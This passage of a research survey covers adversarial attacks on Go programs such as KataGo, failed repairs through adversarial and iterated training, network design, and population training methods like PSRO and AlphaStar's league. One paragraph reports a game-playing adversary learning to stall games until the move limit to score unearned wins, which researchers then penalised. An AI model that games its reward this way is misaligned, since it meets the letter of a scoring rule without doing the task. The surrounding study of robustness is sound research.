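Wu attributes the weakness to how the network processes a group of stones, not to how it responds to a particular opponent. This explanation and the rarity of ring-shaped groups in self-play suggest an error that training did not remove.

### Other programs and a human attacker

The cyclic adversary also won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo without further training. Both programs ran at settings where they should be stronger than any human. The adversary's search was at a disadvantage because it still predicted KataGo's replies, and the other programs often played different moves.

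Tony Wang, first author of the KataGo study, argued in an online discussion that even a 3.5% win rate proves a flaw. He calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would be among the top 250 players. The adversary is far below that level in ordinary play, and it won these games with the same cyclic attack.

Pelrine then learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, and used it without a computer's help. His method had three stages:

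1. Build a small group and lure the program into surrounding it with a ring.
2. Surround the ring from the outside.
3. Make the capture certain before the program notices the danger, while holding enough of the rest of the board to win.

On KGS, an online Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. It was the strongest program on the server at the time. FAR AI's *Human games* notes that he captured the ring in the remaining game too, but the program was far enough ahead to win anyway. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A top human player given that advantage would almost never lose. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096.

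Other players have since used the attack against the programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, so the weakness is not limited to one KataGo network and does not depend on an exact sequence of moves. Pelrine's results also answer the objection about scoring, because the cyclic attack actually captures KataGo's stones. The outcome does not depend on how the rules treat dead stones at the end of the game.

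The adversary won few of its games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, but it had learned its tactics against KataGo and may have depended on KataGo's particular habits while building the ring. A person can adjust when the program makes an unexpected move, so those two programs may be no safer than KataGo.

### What access to the victim's network contributes

Pelrine did not need KataGo's network to carry out the attack, but the adversary had used it constantly during training. Anyone can get this access to an open-source program by running a copy. With a private program, an attacker might first have to develop the attack on a similar public one, just as the attack used against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo was developed on KataGo.

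An accurate model of the victim's replies matters most at critical moments. In 50 games against KataGo at 1 million visits, the adversary lost nine. In five of those, it had reached a winning position and then lost it. Wang and colleagues returned to the last winning position in each of these five games and had the adversary choose its move again using the recursive search. It found the right move in two of the positions when it simulated KataGo with 10 visits, in three with 100 visits, and in all five with 100,000.

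The standard search made these errors because it modeled KataGo as playing without looking ahead. In some other games it lost, the adversary could have captured the ring at once but delayed because it predicted that KataGo would not defend. The adversary still won most games with this imperfect model of KataGo.

It is less clear how much the access helped in finding the attack. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker without it could train a separate network to imitate the victim, as others have done with simulated robots, but they expect this would require a very large number of Go games. Timbers and colleagues attacked a copy of AlphaZero with a similar search that used the opponent's own policy.

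### The loop from amateur to professional

The cyclic adversary is a very weak Go player. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. FAR AI reports that he beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in both games. The team let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

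| Winner | Loser | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Cyclic adversary | Two games, and the adversary's rank on KGS |
| Cyclic adversary | KataGo at 4,096 visits | 973 wins in 1,000 games |
| KataGo at 4,096 visits | Professional | Estimated from KataGo's results against other programs |
| Professional | Novice | Obvious from the difference in skill |

The games against people were not quite a fair test, because the adversary's search modeled its human opponents as KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of them would have changed the result, since the adversary often did poorly even against other copies of KataGo. A new adversary trained against a particular amateur might do better, but it would be a different player. The loop still holds, because it requires only that this adversary loses to amateurs.

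The adversary loses to novices, so it must beat KataGo by exploiting a weakness specific to KataGo and similar programs, rather than by being a better Go player. If it had won by becoming a better player, the experiment would have shown only a more efficient way to train a program.

### Adding harmless stones to the board

Lan and colleagues tested the program on positions from recorded games instead of playing whole games. They added one or two stones that should have made no difference and checked whether the program then chose a losing move.

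They used KataGo with 800 visits as an examiner to judge the positions. Let V(s) be the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning from the original position s, and s′ the position with the added stones. Q is the chance of winning after a particular move. The program plays a in the original position and a′ in the altered one. The main conditions for a successful attack are:

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1

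|Q(s, a) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15

|Q(s′, a′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5

The added stones barely change the position, but the program switches from a good move to a terrible one. For example, adding the stones might lower the chance of winning from 0.80 to 0.75, and the program's new move might then lower it to 0.20. The original move must still be good in the altered position, so that people can see what the program should have done.

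The examiner could have the same blind spot as the program under attack, so Lan and colleagues gave it a hint by making it consider the best move from the original position.

They tested KataGo on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program from DeepMind, had played against itself. The table gives the share of games in which they found at least one position where the added stones led to a losing move.

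| KataGo's visits | One added stone | Up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

Three amateur players then checked 100 examples from all the experiments. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They recognised every losing move made by a network without search, but only 70% of those made by programs that looked ahead, whose errors were subtler.

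Wang and colleagues criticise this approach for giving the attacker unrealistic powers. When the attacker adds a stone of KataGo's colour, the move history records that KataGo has just chosen a seemingly poor move. An attacker who could force an opponent's moves could also win more easily, for example by making it resign.

Lan and colleagues found that KataGo's network relied too much on the most recent move. When they averaged its output over two different orders of the same moves, the success rate against the network without search fell from 84% to 58% for attacks that added one stone, and from 100% to 89% for attacks that added two. Reliance on the last move therefore explains some of the errors, but probably not most.

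Altered positions can still reveal what a network misjudges, even if no opponent could produce them. Michael Dennis, a member of Wang's team, built one by hand that helped inspire the attack on KataGo. Black can always win from it by connecting a row of separate groups, joining two of them whenever White plays between them. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. But a program might avoid such a position in every real game, and then the error would never make it lose.

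Lan and colleagues had no systematic way to steer a program into the positions they found, and they describe this as an open problem. The cyclic adversary steers programs into one type of position, starting from an empty board and playing only legal moves.

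## Attempts to repair the Go programs

KataGo's developers began to repair the program in December 2022, soon after the cyclic attack became known. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that repair and two of their own. One of theirs alternated rounds of attack and defence, and the other used a different type of neural network from KataGo's. The original adversary almost never beat the developers' repaired program or the one trained in alternating rounds, and it won only a few games against the one with the different network. But new adversaries beat all three, usually by capturing a ring of stones, as the original had.

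Go ought to be a good game for such repairs, because an opponent can attack only with legal moves and the defence is easy to explain. KataGo only has to capture the small group inside the ring before its opponent captures the ring, and that group has few liberties and no way to escape. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur can do this almost every time.

### Training on positions from the attack

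The developers' repair uses ordinary self-play, but starts a small share of training games from positions in which a cyclic attack is already under way. KataGo plays both sides from there and learns from the result whether the ring survived. The share grew from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring and the developers added them.

The original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%) against KataGo's May 2023 network without search, according to FAR AI's *Early adversarial training*. It had won every game against the 2022 network without search. Wang and colleagues then *fine-tuned* the adversary, continuing its training for another 168 million steps against the May 2023 network. The fine-tuned adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000. It still captured a ring, but in the middle of one side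 of the board instead of the corner.

Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, which had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much of this adversarial training as the May 2023 network. Each row of the table shows a different adversary, trained against the network in that row.

| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search | Adversary's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
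|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | 97% | 82% at 1,000,000 visits | 10% |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits | 9% |

Some of the adversaries were better than others, so the rise from 47% to 75% does not mean that the repair made KataGo easier to beat. The May 2024 adversary also played the December 2023 network and won 35% of games at 65,536 visits. The adversary trained against the December network won only 27%, so its results understated how vulnerable that network was. The May 2024 adversary also needed less fine-tuning, 293 GPU-days compared with 1,098.

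The December 2023 adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it used a narrower attack because the repair had left fewer options. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this attack to the training games, and by May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. The next adversary got around the change by making KataGo build a larger, more elongated ring.

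Pelrine also reproduced both of these attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. The first took him more than 20 attempts with KataGo at 512 visits. According to FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training*, he disguised the final threat in the game he won by threatening to cut off some stones attached to the ring, which would have been a natural move even if he were not attacking the ring itself. The attack with the larger ring was easier, and he succeeded on his third attempt with KataGo at 4,096 visits.

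The same kind of training did repair a different weakness. Early versions of KataGo misplayed the "Flying Dagger", a complicated sequence of opening moves in a corner, until the developers added positions from it to the training games. The Flying Dagger always starts in the same way, so it has a limited number of variations, whereas a ring can have almost any size, location and contents. David Wu, KataGo's creator, wrote in a LessWrong discussion of FAR AI's *Beyond the Board* that he put little weight on which variant of the ring a particular adversary found, because so many are possible.

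### The gift attack

To look for other weaknesses, Tseng and colleagues started a new adversary from an early copy of the cyclic one, saved before it had learned to build rings. They trained it against the December 2023 network, and it found an attack that did not use a ring. In this *gift attack*, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and brings a dead group back to life:

1. The adversary has a dead group with only one secure empty space, or *eye*. It needs two to live. Next to the group is a small gap that contains one of KataGo's stones.
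2. KataGo adds a second stone in the gap.
3. The adversary captures both stones by playing a single stone.
4. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return. But this would recreate the position from before step 2, and the *superko* rule forbids repeating an earlier position.
5. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary completes its second eye.

In one of FAR AI's published games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. Its first gift, at move 206, was still harmless. After the adversary formed an eye at move 263, another gift in the same place would save the adversary's whole group, and KataGo made that gift at move 344. It repeated the error on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

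KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. The gift would not have helped KataGo even if the rules had allowed it to recapture.

The adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, although Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network is superhuman at 64 visits. Training the adversary took 6% as much compute as training KataGo. The adversary's win rate fell sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine made the attack work only against KataGo at 1 visit, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never gave Pelrine the stones the attack needed.

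The team thinks search protects KataGo here because the punishment follows within a few moves. For the attack to work, KataGo's search has to examine the gift enough to choose it, but not enough to find the punishment. In the cyclic attack, the punishment can come much later.

During training, the adversary also learned to prolong games with long series of captures and recaptures until they reached the limit of 900 moves, when the program scored the board as it stood. The researchers worried that it might learn to stall in positions that counted as wins only because the game had stopped early. They began to count games that reached the limit as losses, which cut the share of such games from 59% to 22%. They then made the penalty larger than that for any ordinary defeat, which eliminated them.

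After the developers added positions from the gift attack to KataGo's training, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Both times, KataGo learned to handle a known attack within a few months.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If each repair stops only the attacks it has seen, a longer series of attacks might eventually cover them all. Gleave and colleagues had suggested this for the simulated robots but did not try it. Tseng and colleagues tried it with KataGo, in a method they call *iterated adversarial training*:

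1. Start with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary.
2. Freeze the adversary and train KataGo until its win rate levels off. KataGo plays 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its normal skills.
3. Freeze the new KataGo and train the adversary until it wins most games at a chosen number of visits or uses up its computing budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

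KataGo learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary. Self-play games therefore supply about 90% of the moves it learns from:

(2 × 0.82) / (2 × 0.82 + 0.18) ≈ 0.90

The share of games involving the attack is still far higher than in the developers' repair. KataGo also plays whole games against the adversary, so nobody has to choose suitable positions by hand.

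The team ran nine rounds, which produced victims 1 to 9 and adversaries 1 to 9. Each victim learned quickly, with victims 2, 3 and 4 taking only 8 to 16 GPU-days each. With 256 visits per move, every victim soon beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95% of games. But the victims rarely won every game, even though the adversaries were poor Go players, and they remained vulnerable when they used very little search.

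The researchers then played every adversary against every victim. With 16 or more visits, a victim usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. Each adversary typically beat its own victim and all the earlier ones, although adversaries 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against their own victims at 16 or more visits.

These results are evidence against one explanation for why such repairs fail. A commenter in an online discussion of the original attack had speculated that KataGo might learn to avoid rings in one corner, forget this when the adversary moved to another, and repeat the cycle. The victims did not forget, probably because their store of training games was large enough to keep the games from every earlier round. Each new adversary instead won with another variant of the attack.

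The variants differed mostly in the group inside the ring. Adversary 2 made this group very large. Adversaries 4 to 6 made it small and placed it at the edge of their own territory, so that KataGo came in to surround it. Adversary 9 made it a small diamond of stones. A person who can defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against them all, but KataGo had to learn each defense separately.

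The team tested victim 9 with adversary 9, which no victim had trained against. They also trained two new adversaries that had never played victims 1 to 8. The table compares the results with those of the 2022 KataGo, playing at the same number of visits as victim 9.

| Opponent | Victim 9's visits | Opponent's wins | Opponent's training compute, as a share of victim 9's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 KataGo | 4,096 | 66% | 77% |
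| Adversary 9 | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Adversary 9 | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| "Atari" adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| "Atari" adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| "Stalling" adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| "Stalling" adversary | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

The "atari" adversary started from the same early copy as the gift adversary, so it had to discover rings for itself. It leaves many of its own stones in *atari*, meaning they have only one liberty left. It gets victim 9 to build a ring held together by pairs of stones with a gap between them. Such a link is normally strong, because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the owner can connect through the other. Finally, the adversary threatens to break one of these links. Victim 9 could save the ring by capturing some of the stones in atari, but it repairs the link instead and loses the whole ring. The "stalling" adversary, which started from the finished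 cyclic adversary, passes on its first few moves and then builds its own ring.

Both new adversaries stopped improving without learning to beat victim 9 at 4,096 visits. The original adversary's success had spread rapidly to high visit counts, so victim 9 was clearly harder to attack, but it's difficult to tell by how much. The original adversary had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before its win rate suddenly jumped. Adversary 9 won 42% of games at 65,536 visits after training against victim 9 at no more than 512. The new adversaries may have failed because of where their training started, not because victim 9 had no other weaknesses.

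The "atari" adversary still won 13% of games without looking ahead, so the adversaries did not win at 512 visits only by searching more than victim 9.

Across the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to train the victims. This limited the number of rounds and the quality of the later ones. To save compute, Tseng and colleagues trained adversaries 6 and 8 for only about 300 GPU-days each, against victims that used no more than 16 visits. They doubt that training against such weak adversaries helped the next victims much.

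### Whether the network's design is to blame

KataGo and most other strong Go programs use a *convolutional network*. Each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information from the far side of the board has to pass through many layers. Wu suggested that such a network may learn a local rule for judging groups, which fails for large rings.

To test this idea, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a type of network developed for images. The network divides the board into squares of two by two points. In every layer, *attention* can compare each square with all the others, so information can cross the board in a single step. The team trained the program from scratch by self-play, without KataGo's games, in 563 GPU-days.

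The resulting program was a strong player, with an estimated rating of 3,863 at 32,768 visits, just below the highest rating a human has ever reached, and 3,974 at 65,536 visits. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after misplaying the Flying Dagger, which its training had not included.

The transformer was still vulnerable to rings. FAR AI's *Vision transformer* reports that the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, despite having trained only against KataGo. After another 409 GPU-days of training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games with the transformer at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that setting.

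The researchers then built a position with a ring on an 11×11 board. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the transformer put White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also evaluated the unbroken ring correctly.

This comparison also suggests that delay helps the attacks but does not fully explain them. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* proposed that the attacks delay the disaster for so many moves that the network does not detect the danger, and the search then neglects the moves leading to it. However, breaking the ring with one stone completely changed the transformer's estimate, even though it probably did little to change how far ahead the program had to look.

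The transformer has only 16 layers, so a much deeper one might still learn to handle rings. Tseng and colleagues don't rule this out, but they doubt that a few more layers would help. If a lack of depth were the problem, a smaller board should make the task easier, but the transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13×13 board.

A mixed design has given better results. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, present ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They compared a ten-block ResTNet with a ten-block purely convolutional network. Both learned 19×19 Go by imitating a million games between strong human players.

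| | Convolutional network | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against four versions of KataGo | 53.6% | 60.9% |
| Mean squared error in recognising rings | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| "Attack probability" in 24 games from Wang's team | 70.44% | 23.91% |

The network's design therefore seems to affect how well it handles rings. But the last row comes from 24 existing games with the cyclic adversary, which was not trained to beat ResTNet. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also did well against the original adversary, then lost most of its games to a fine-tuned one. ResTNet might also lose to an adversary fine-tuned against it.

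The convolutional network in this comparison learned entirely from human games, yet its attack probability was still about 70%. This suggests that self-play is not necessary for the weakness either, although Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is a likely cause if convolution is not. The evidence is limited because the network was small and nobody trained an adversary against it.

Wu's hypothesis could still be true in a broader form, in which a network of any design may keep a faulty rule if its training games contain too few rings. Rings are probably rare in human games as well as in self-play.

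### Old weaknesses or new ones

Games between the new adversaries and older versions of KataGo help to show whether the repairs introduced the weaknesses.

The weaknesses found during the nine rounds of training were mostly present in earlier versions too. Adversary 9 trained only against victim 9, but it beat every earlier version in the series, even at 4,096 visits. The earliest was the 2022 KataGo, which had no adversarial training. The repairs therefore removed some forms of the weakness but left others in place.

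It is harder to tell whether the gift attack exploits an old weakness or one that appeared later, perhaps because of the repair. Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged positions from the attack, but the gift adversary won no games against the 2022 KataGo, even when KataGo used only 4 visits. He thinks the adversary had specialised in leading the December 2023 network into those positions and could not do the same with other networks.

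Wu's test is more direct and makes it more likely that the weakness is old, although Tseng and colleagues report no figures from it. The 2022 and December 2023 networks also differ in design and amount of ordinary training, so their games against the adversary could not have isolated the effect of the repair. A better comparison would use the last network before the repair began, which the team identified but did not attack.

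The researchers tested copies of the vision transformer saved during its training. Vulnerability to the cyclic attack appeared early and showed no sign of decreasing, and stronger copies were generally more vulnerable. A small convolutional network trained in the same way for comparison showed the same pattern, but became vulnerable at a lower playing strength.

Training seems to have created this weakness, but early copies of the transformer may have survived only because they made unnecessary defensive moves, as an early KataGo sometimes did. The team tested these copies in whole games, so the results don't show whether they judged rings better than later copies did.

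The researchers also replaced the transformer with a larger one twice during training. Each new network started with random parameters and learned from games that the smaller networks had already played. The vulnerability fell at each switch but quickly returned, before the new network had played any games of its own. Like the network trained on human games, these transformers could develop the weakness just by learning from recorded games.

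### What the repairs gained

Training against a known attack works and takes little compute. It nearly eliminated the original adversary's wins, and later those of the gift attack. It also made search a better defence. The original adversary won 72% of games against the 2022 KataGo at 10 million visits, whereas no adversary has won more than 56% against a repaired KataGo at 65,536 visits.

The repairs did much less to increase the compute needed to find a new attack. Training the original adversary took 10% as much compute as training the network it beat. For the May 2024 KataGo, the figure was 9%, but most of that was the adversary's earlier training against other networks, and the new fine-tuning took 0.7%. Victim 9 was harder to beat when it used a lot of search, and the figure for adversary 9 was 26%.

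The nine rounds also made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, victim 9's estimated rating was 5,017, which is 107 points below the 2022 KataGo's but still far above any human's. The attack games may not be the only cause, because the researchers had also simplified the experiment by switching off several features of KataGo's normal training, such as handicap games and games that branch off from earlier ones.

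In May 2024, KataGo's developers began to release stronger networks with a larger design, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. A participant in a 2026 online discussion reported that KataGo's latest major release supports transformers, and that its developers describe them as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. Tseng and colleagues had found the opposite with their own transformer, so the newer designs are probably better than theirs. But greater strength in ordinary play did not protect the earlier networks, and testing whether the latest ones still misjudge rings would require training a new adversary.

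Tseng and colleagues think it may be possible to fully protect a Go program by training it against enough different attacks. That would require either a much more efficient way of producing attacks or a program that could learn a general defence from a few examples. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while an attacker practises against it, so that the attacker has no fixed target. Another suggestion is to replace ordinary self-play with methods that might discover the cyclic attack during the original training, such as Lanctot and colleagues' policy-space response oracles.

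## Training against many different opponents

The repairs to KataGo stopped the attacks they covered but not the next ones. *Population training* is meant to prepare an agent for more attacks in advance by training it against a set of different opponents. This discourages forgetting and specialisation, but the agent gets no practice with errors that none of the opponents trigger, so the method's success depends heavily on how new opponents are added.

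### Policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017, is the standard algorithm of this kind. An *oracle* here is a procedure that finds a best response. PSRO works as follows:

1. Start with one policy for each player, such as random play.
2. Play every policy for one player against every policy for the other, and record the average scores in a table.
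3. Treat the table as a small game in which a player's only move is to choose a policy. Compute a *mixture* for each player, which gives each of that player's policies a probability.
4. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn at random from the other player's mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the sets and return to step 2.

If step 3 finds a Nash equilibrium of the table and step 4 finds exact best responses, the procedure is the older *double oracle* algorithm, which is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game.

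Rock-paper-scissors takes two rounds when both players start with only rock:

| Stage | Policies in each set | Equilibrium of the table | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| After round 1 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| After round 2 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing gains | 0 |

Paper never does worse than rock in the two-policy table, so the equilibrium after round 1 puts all its weight on paper. A learner that responded only to the latest policy would cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back forever. PSRO keeps all three policies and stops, but exploitability stays at its maximum until it adds the third. Lanctot and colleagues point out that the double oracle algorithm may have to add every policy in the game, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

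Several other training methods are PSRO with a different mixture in step 3. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives repeated best response, and equal weight on all earlier policies gives fictitious play. An equilibrium mixture may give some policies zero probability, so new policies get no practice in the positions that only those opponents produce.

Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy a minimum probability of γ divided by the number of policies. With γ = 0.4, the mixture after round 1 becomes 20% rock and 80% paper. Scissors is still the best response, but it now averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so exploitability falls from 1 to 0.6. In their experiments with Leduc poker, γ = 0.4 also gave the lowest exploitability.

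Lanctot and colleagues tested a parallel version of PSRO in laser tag, where agents trained in pairs had relied heavily on their partners' habits. With the new method, swapping partners between training runs lowered the score by 5.5% on the smallest map, compared with 34% for agents trained in pairs, and by 15% on the largest, compared with 72%. In Leduc poker, PSRO reduced exploitability faster at first than neural fictitious self-play but levelled off at a higher value. The researchers think this is because PSRO chooses a whole policy at the start of a hand, while neural fictitious self-play learns how to vary its play at each decision.

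### Cheaper best responses

Each round of PSRO trains a new policy for every player, often from scratch, and the table keeps growing. With 100 policies for each of two players, the table has 10,000 entries. Developers with a fixed budget have to stop the training in step 4 early. *DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) points out that the population then fills up with undertrained policies. These weak opponents may fail to exploit errors that better-trained ones would exploit.

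*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) reduces the number of training games by collecting one batch per round and training every player's new policy on it. In Leduc poker, 100 rounds with 10,000 training games per batch took 1 million games. Standard PSRO would need 2 million because it collects a separate batch for each of the two players.

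The simplest version of this method stalled at a higher exploitability than standard PSRO. Its games contained only moves the current mixtures made, so there was no data on other moves to train the new policies. The same gap in experience leaves hidden weaknesses in self-play.

The best remedy was to have each player, with probability δ, follow the new policy still in training instead of its mixture. At δ = 0.5, this was nearly as accurate as standard PSRO and used half as many games. Occasionally replacing a shared round with a standard one closed most of the remaining gap in accuracy. Purely random moves helped less, and when they made up more than 40% of play, the results were worse than with no exploration.

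Bighashdel and colleagues also prove that if each new policy is within ε of a best response to the altered mixture, the final policies are within ε + 2Rδ of an equilibrium, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. At δ = 0.5, the setting that worked best, the second term equals R. No player can gain more than R by changing policy, so the bound guarantees nothing there. The evidence for that setting is experimental, and the exact measurements come from games as small as Leduc poker.

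### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a *league* of agents with different aims. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described it in 2019 in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The league includes *exploiters*, which are adversaries that train alongside the agents they attack. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models*, summarises the three roles:

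| Role | Opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and earlier versions of every agent | Become the finished player |
| Main exploiter | Main agents | Find weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiter | Earlier versions of every agent | Find weaknesses common to the whole league |

The league regularly saves frozen copies of its agents and adds them to the pool of opponents. An exploiter that finds a weakness becomes a training opponent for the main agent, even if it plays badly against every other agent. In self-play, such a policy would probably disappear as soon as it lost to the current agent.

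Exploiters also reset from time to time. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes a simulated football league in which the exploiter resets in every generation and then trains only against the newest main agent. AlphaStar's exploiters reset to a policy that imitates human players. Resetting helps an exploiter find a different attack, whereas one that continues from its old policy may only adjust the same attack.

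The league chooses many opponents by a rule called *prioritised fictitious self-play*. If the agent beats a given opponent in a fraction w of their games, that opponent's chance of selection is proportional to:

(1 − w)^p

A larger p concentrates training games on difficult opponents. Suppose the agent beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 10% of games. With p = 1, these opponents receive about 7%, 33% and 60% of the training games. With p = 2, the shares are about 1%, 23% and 76%. Uniform selection would give a third of the games to the opponent that the agent already beats 90% of the time.

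AlphaStar's main agents played 35% of their games against their current selves and 50% against opponents chosen from the whole league by this rule. The remaining 15% were against past main exploiters and older main agents that they could no longer beat.

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of this design by leaving them out, in a simpler setting with one map and one of the game's three races. Adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agents' rating, and adding league exploiters raised it again. Agents trained by self-play alone reached almost the same rating as agents trained with both self-play and the selection rule, but they lost more often to their own past versions. Varied opponents therefore reduced forgetting, though this barely showed in the ratings, which are also weak evidence about hidden weaknesses.

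OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, became very strong with much less variety in its opponents. It played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions, as Berner, Brockman and colleagues reported in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The past versions gave it some protection against forgetting. But they had all trained to win the game, and no agent trained specifically to find OpenAI Five's weaknesses.

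### New adversaries in Street Fighter

A more direct test is to freeze the finished agents and train new adversaries against them. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) did this in *FightLadder*, using the fighting game Street Fighter II with both players controlling the same character. They compared five training methods, all starting from a policy trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent.

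In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the player on the left of the screen and the second for the player on the right. The last column gives the new adversary's average win rate over three training runs.

| Training method | Training steps (millions) | Highest Elo rating | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
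| Independent learning at two speeds | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

The league and PSRO produced the highest-rated agents, but the ratings were almost no guide to how the agents fared against a new adversary. Based on the ratings, the best left-hand league agent would beat the best right-hand independent learner in about 95% of games. Yet adversaries beat the left-hand league agent almost as often as they beat the left-hand independent learner, and they beat the right-hand league agent slightly more often than the right-hand independent learner.

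Li and colleagues conclude that methods such as the league and PSRO can make a policy more robust, because agents trained with them lost less often than the starting policy. The table gives little evidence that the variety of opponents caused this improvement, because independent learning lowered the adversary's win rate by a similar amount with about a fourteenth of the league's training.

The agents also had obvious faults. People could beat them fairly consistently by defending and making well-timed low kicks, and the game's built-in opponents had higher ratings than most of them. A stronger league might do better. Starting all the agents from the same policy may also have contributed to these faults, since agents can keep an error they share if none of them learns to exploit it.

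Win rates this close to 100% could also hide differences in how long an adversary must train to beat each victim, because Li and colleagues trained every adversary until it stopped improving and reported only the final result.

### How much longer an attack takes

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, measured how long the attack took. They alternated between training a main agent, the *protagonist*, and training n opponents that differed only in their random starting parameters. Each opponent got as many training steps as the protagonist, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues had divided a fixed amount of training among their adversaries. Equal training avoided undertrained opponents but brought the total to n + 1 times the protagonist's steps.

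The first game was laser tag, changed so that a tagged player lost a point, which made the game zero-sum. Each victim trained for 25 million steps, and each new adversary for up to 50 million. Each method had five victims, and each victim had three adversaries.

The average adversary took the lead against victims trained by self-play after fewer than 15 million steps. Adversaries generally needed more training as the number of opponents the victim had trained against rose from 20 to 80. With 80 opponents, they needed almost twice as many steps as they did against self-play victims, although the increases became smaller as the population grew.

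This protection required about 2 billion training steps (81 × 25 million) against 80 opponents, compared with 25 million for self-play. An adversary that used its full 50 million steps would still have used only about 2.5% as many as the defender.

Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained victims on average. Against self-play victims, the adversaries' average result got worse after about 20 million steps. Self-play victims varied in how hard they were to beat, and adversaries trained less stably against them. It is therefore unclear whether those victims were safer or the attack worked less reliably on them.

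The second game, Simple Push, gave a more encouraging result. The *defender* knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the *aggressor* has to work this out from the defender's movements. The attack did not work in the original game. Czempin and Gleave then added a channel that let each player send one of 50 symbols to the other. The symbols had no effect on the game, so an ideal player would ignore them. But with the channel, an adversary playing the defender scored almost twice as much as the defender from self-play had.

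Training the aggressor against just two opponents removed most of this advantage. New adversaries then needed at least as many training steps as the victim to do better than its training opponents. Populations of 4, 8 and 16 gave no clear further improvement. One likely reason that multiple opponents help is that separately trained opponents send different meaningless symbols, so the aggressor has less reason to react to any of them. Czempin and Gleave also note that Simple Push allows only a handful of broad strategies, while laser tag players can vary their play in many more ways. They suspect that the number of opponents an agent needs depends more on the number of strategies than on the number of possible positions.

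### Programs that fight all their predecessors

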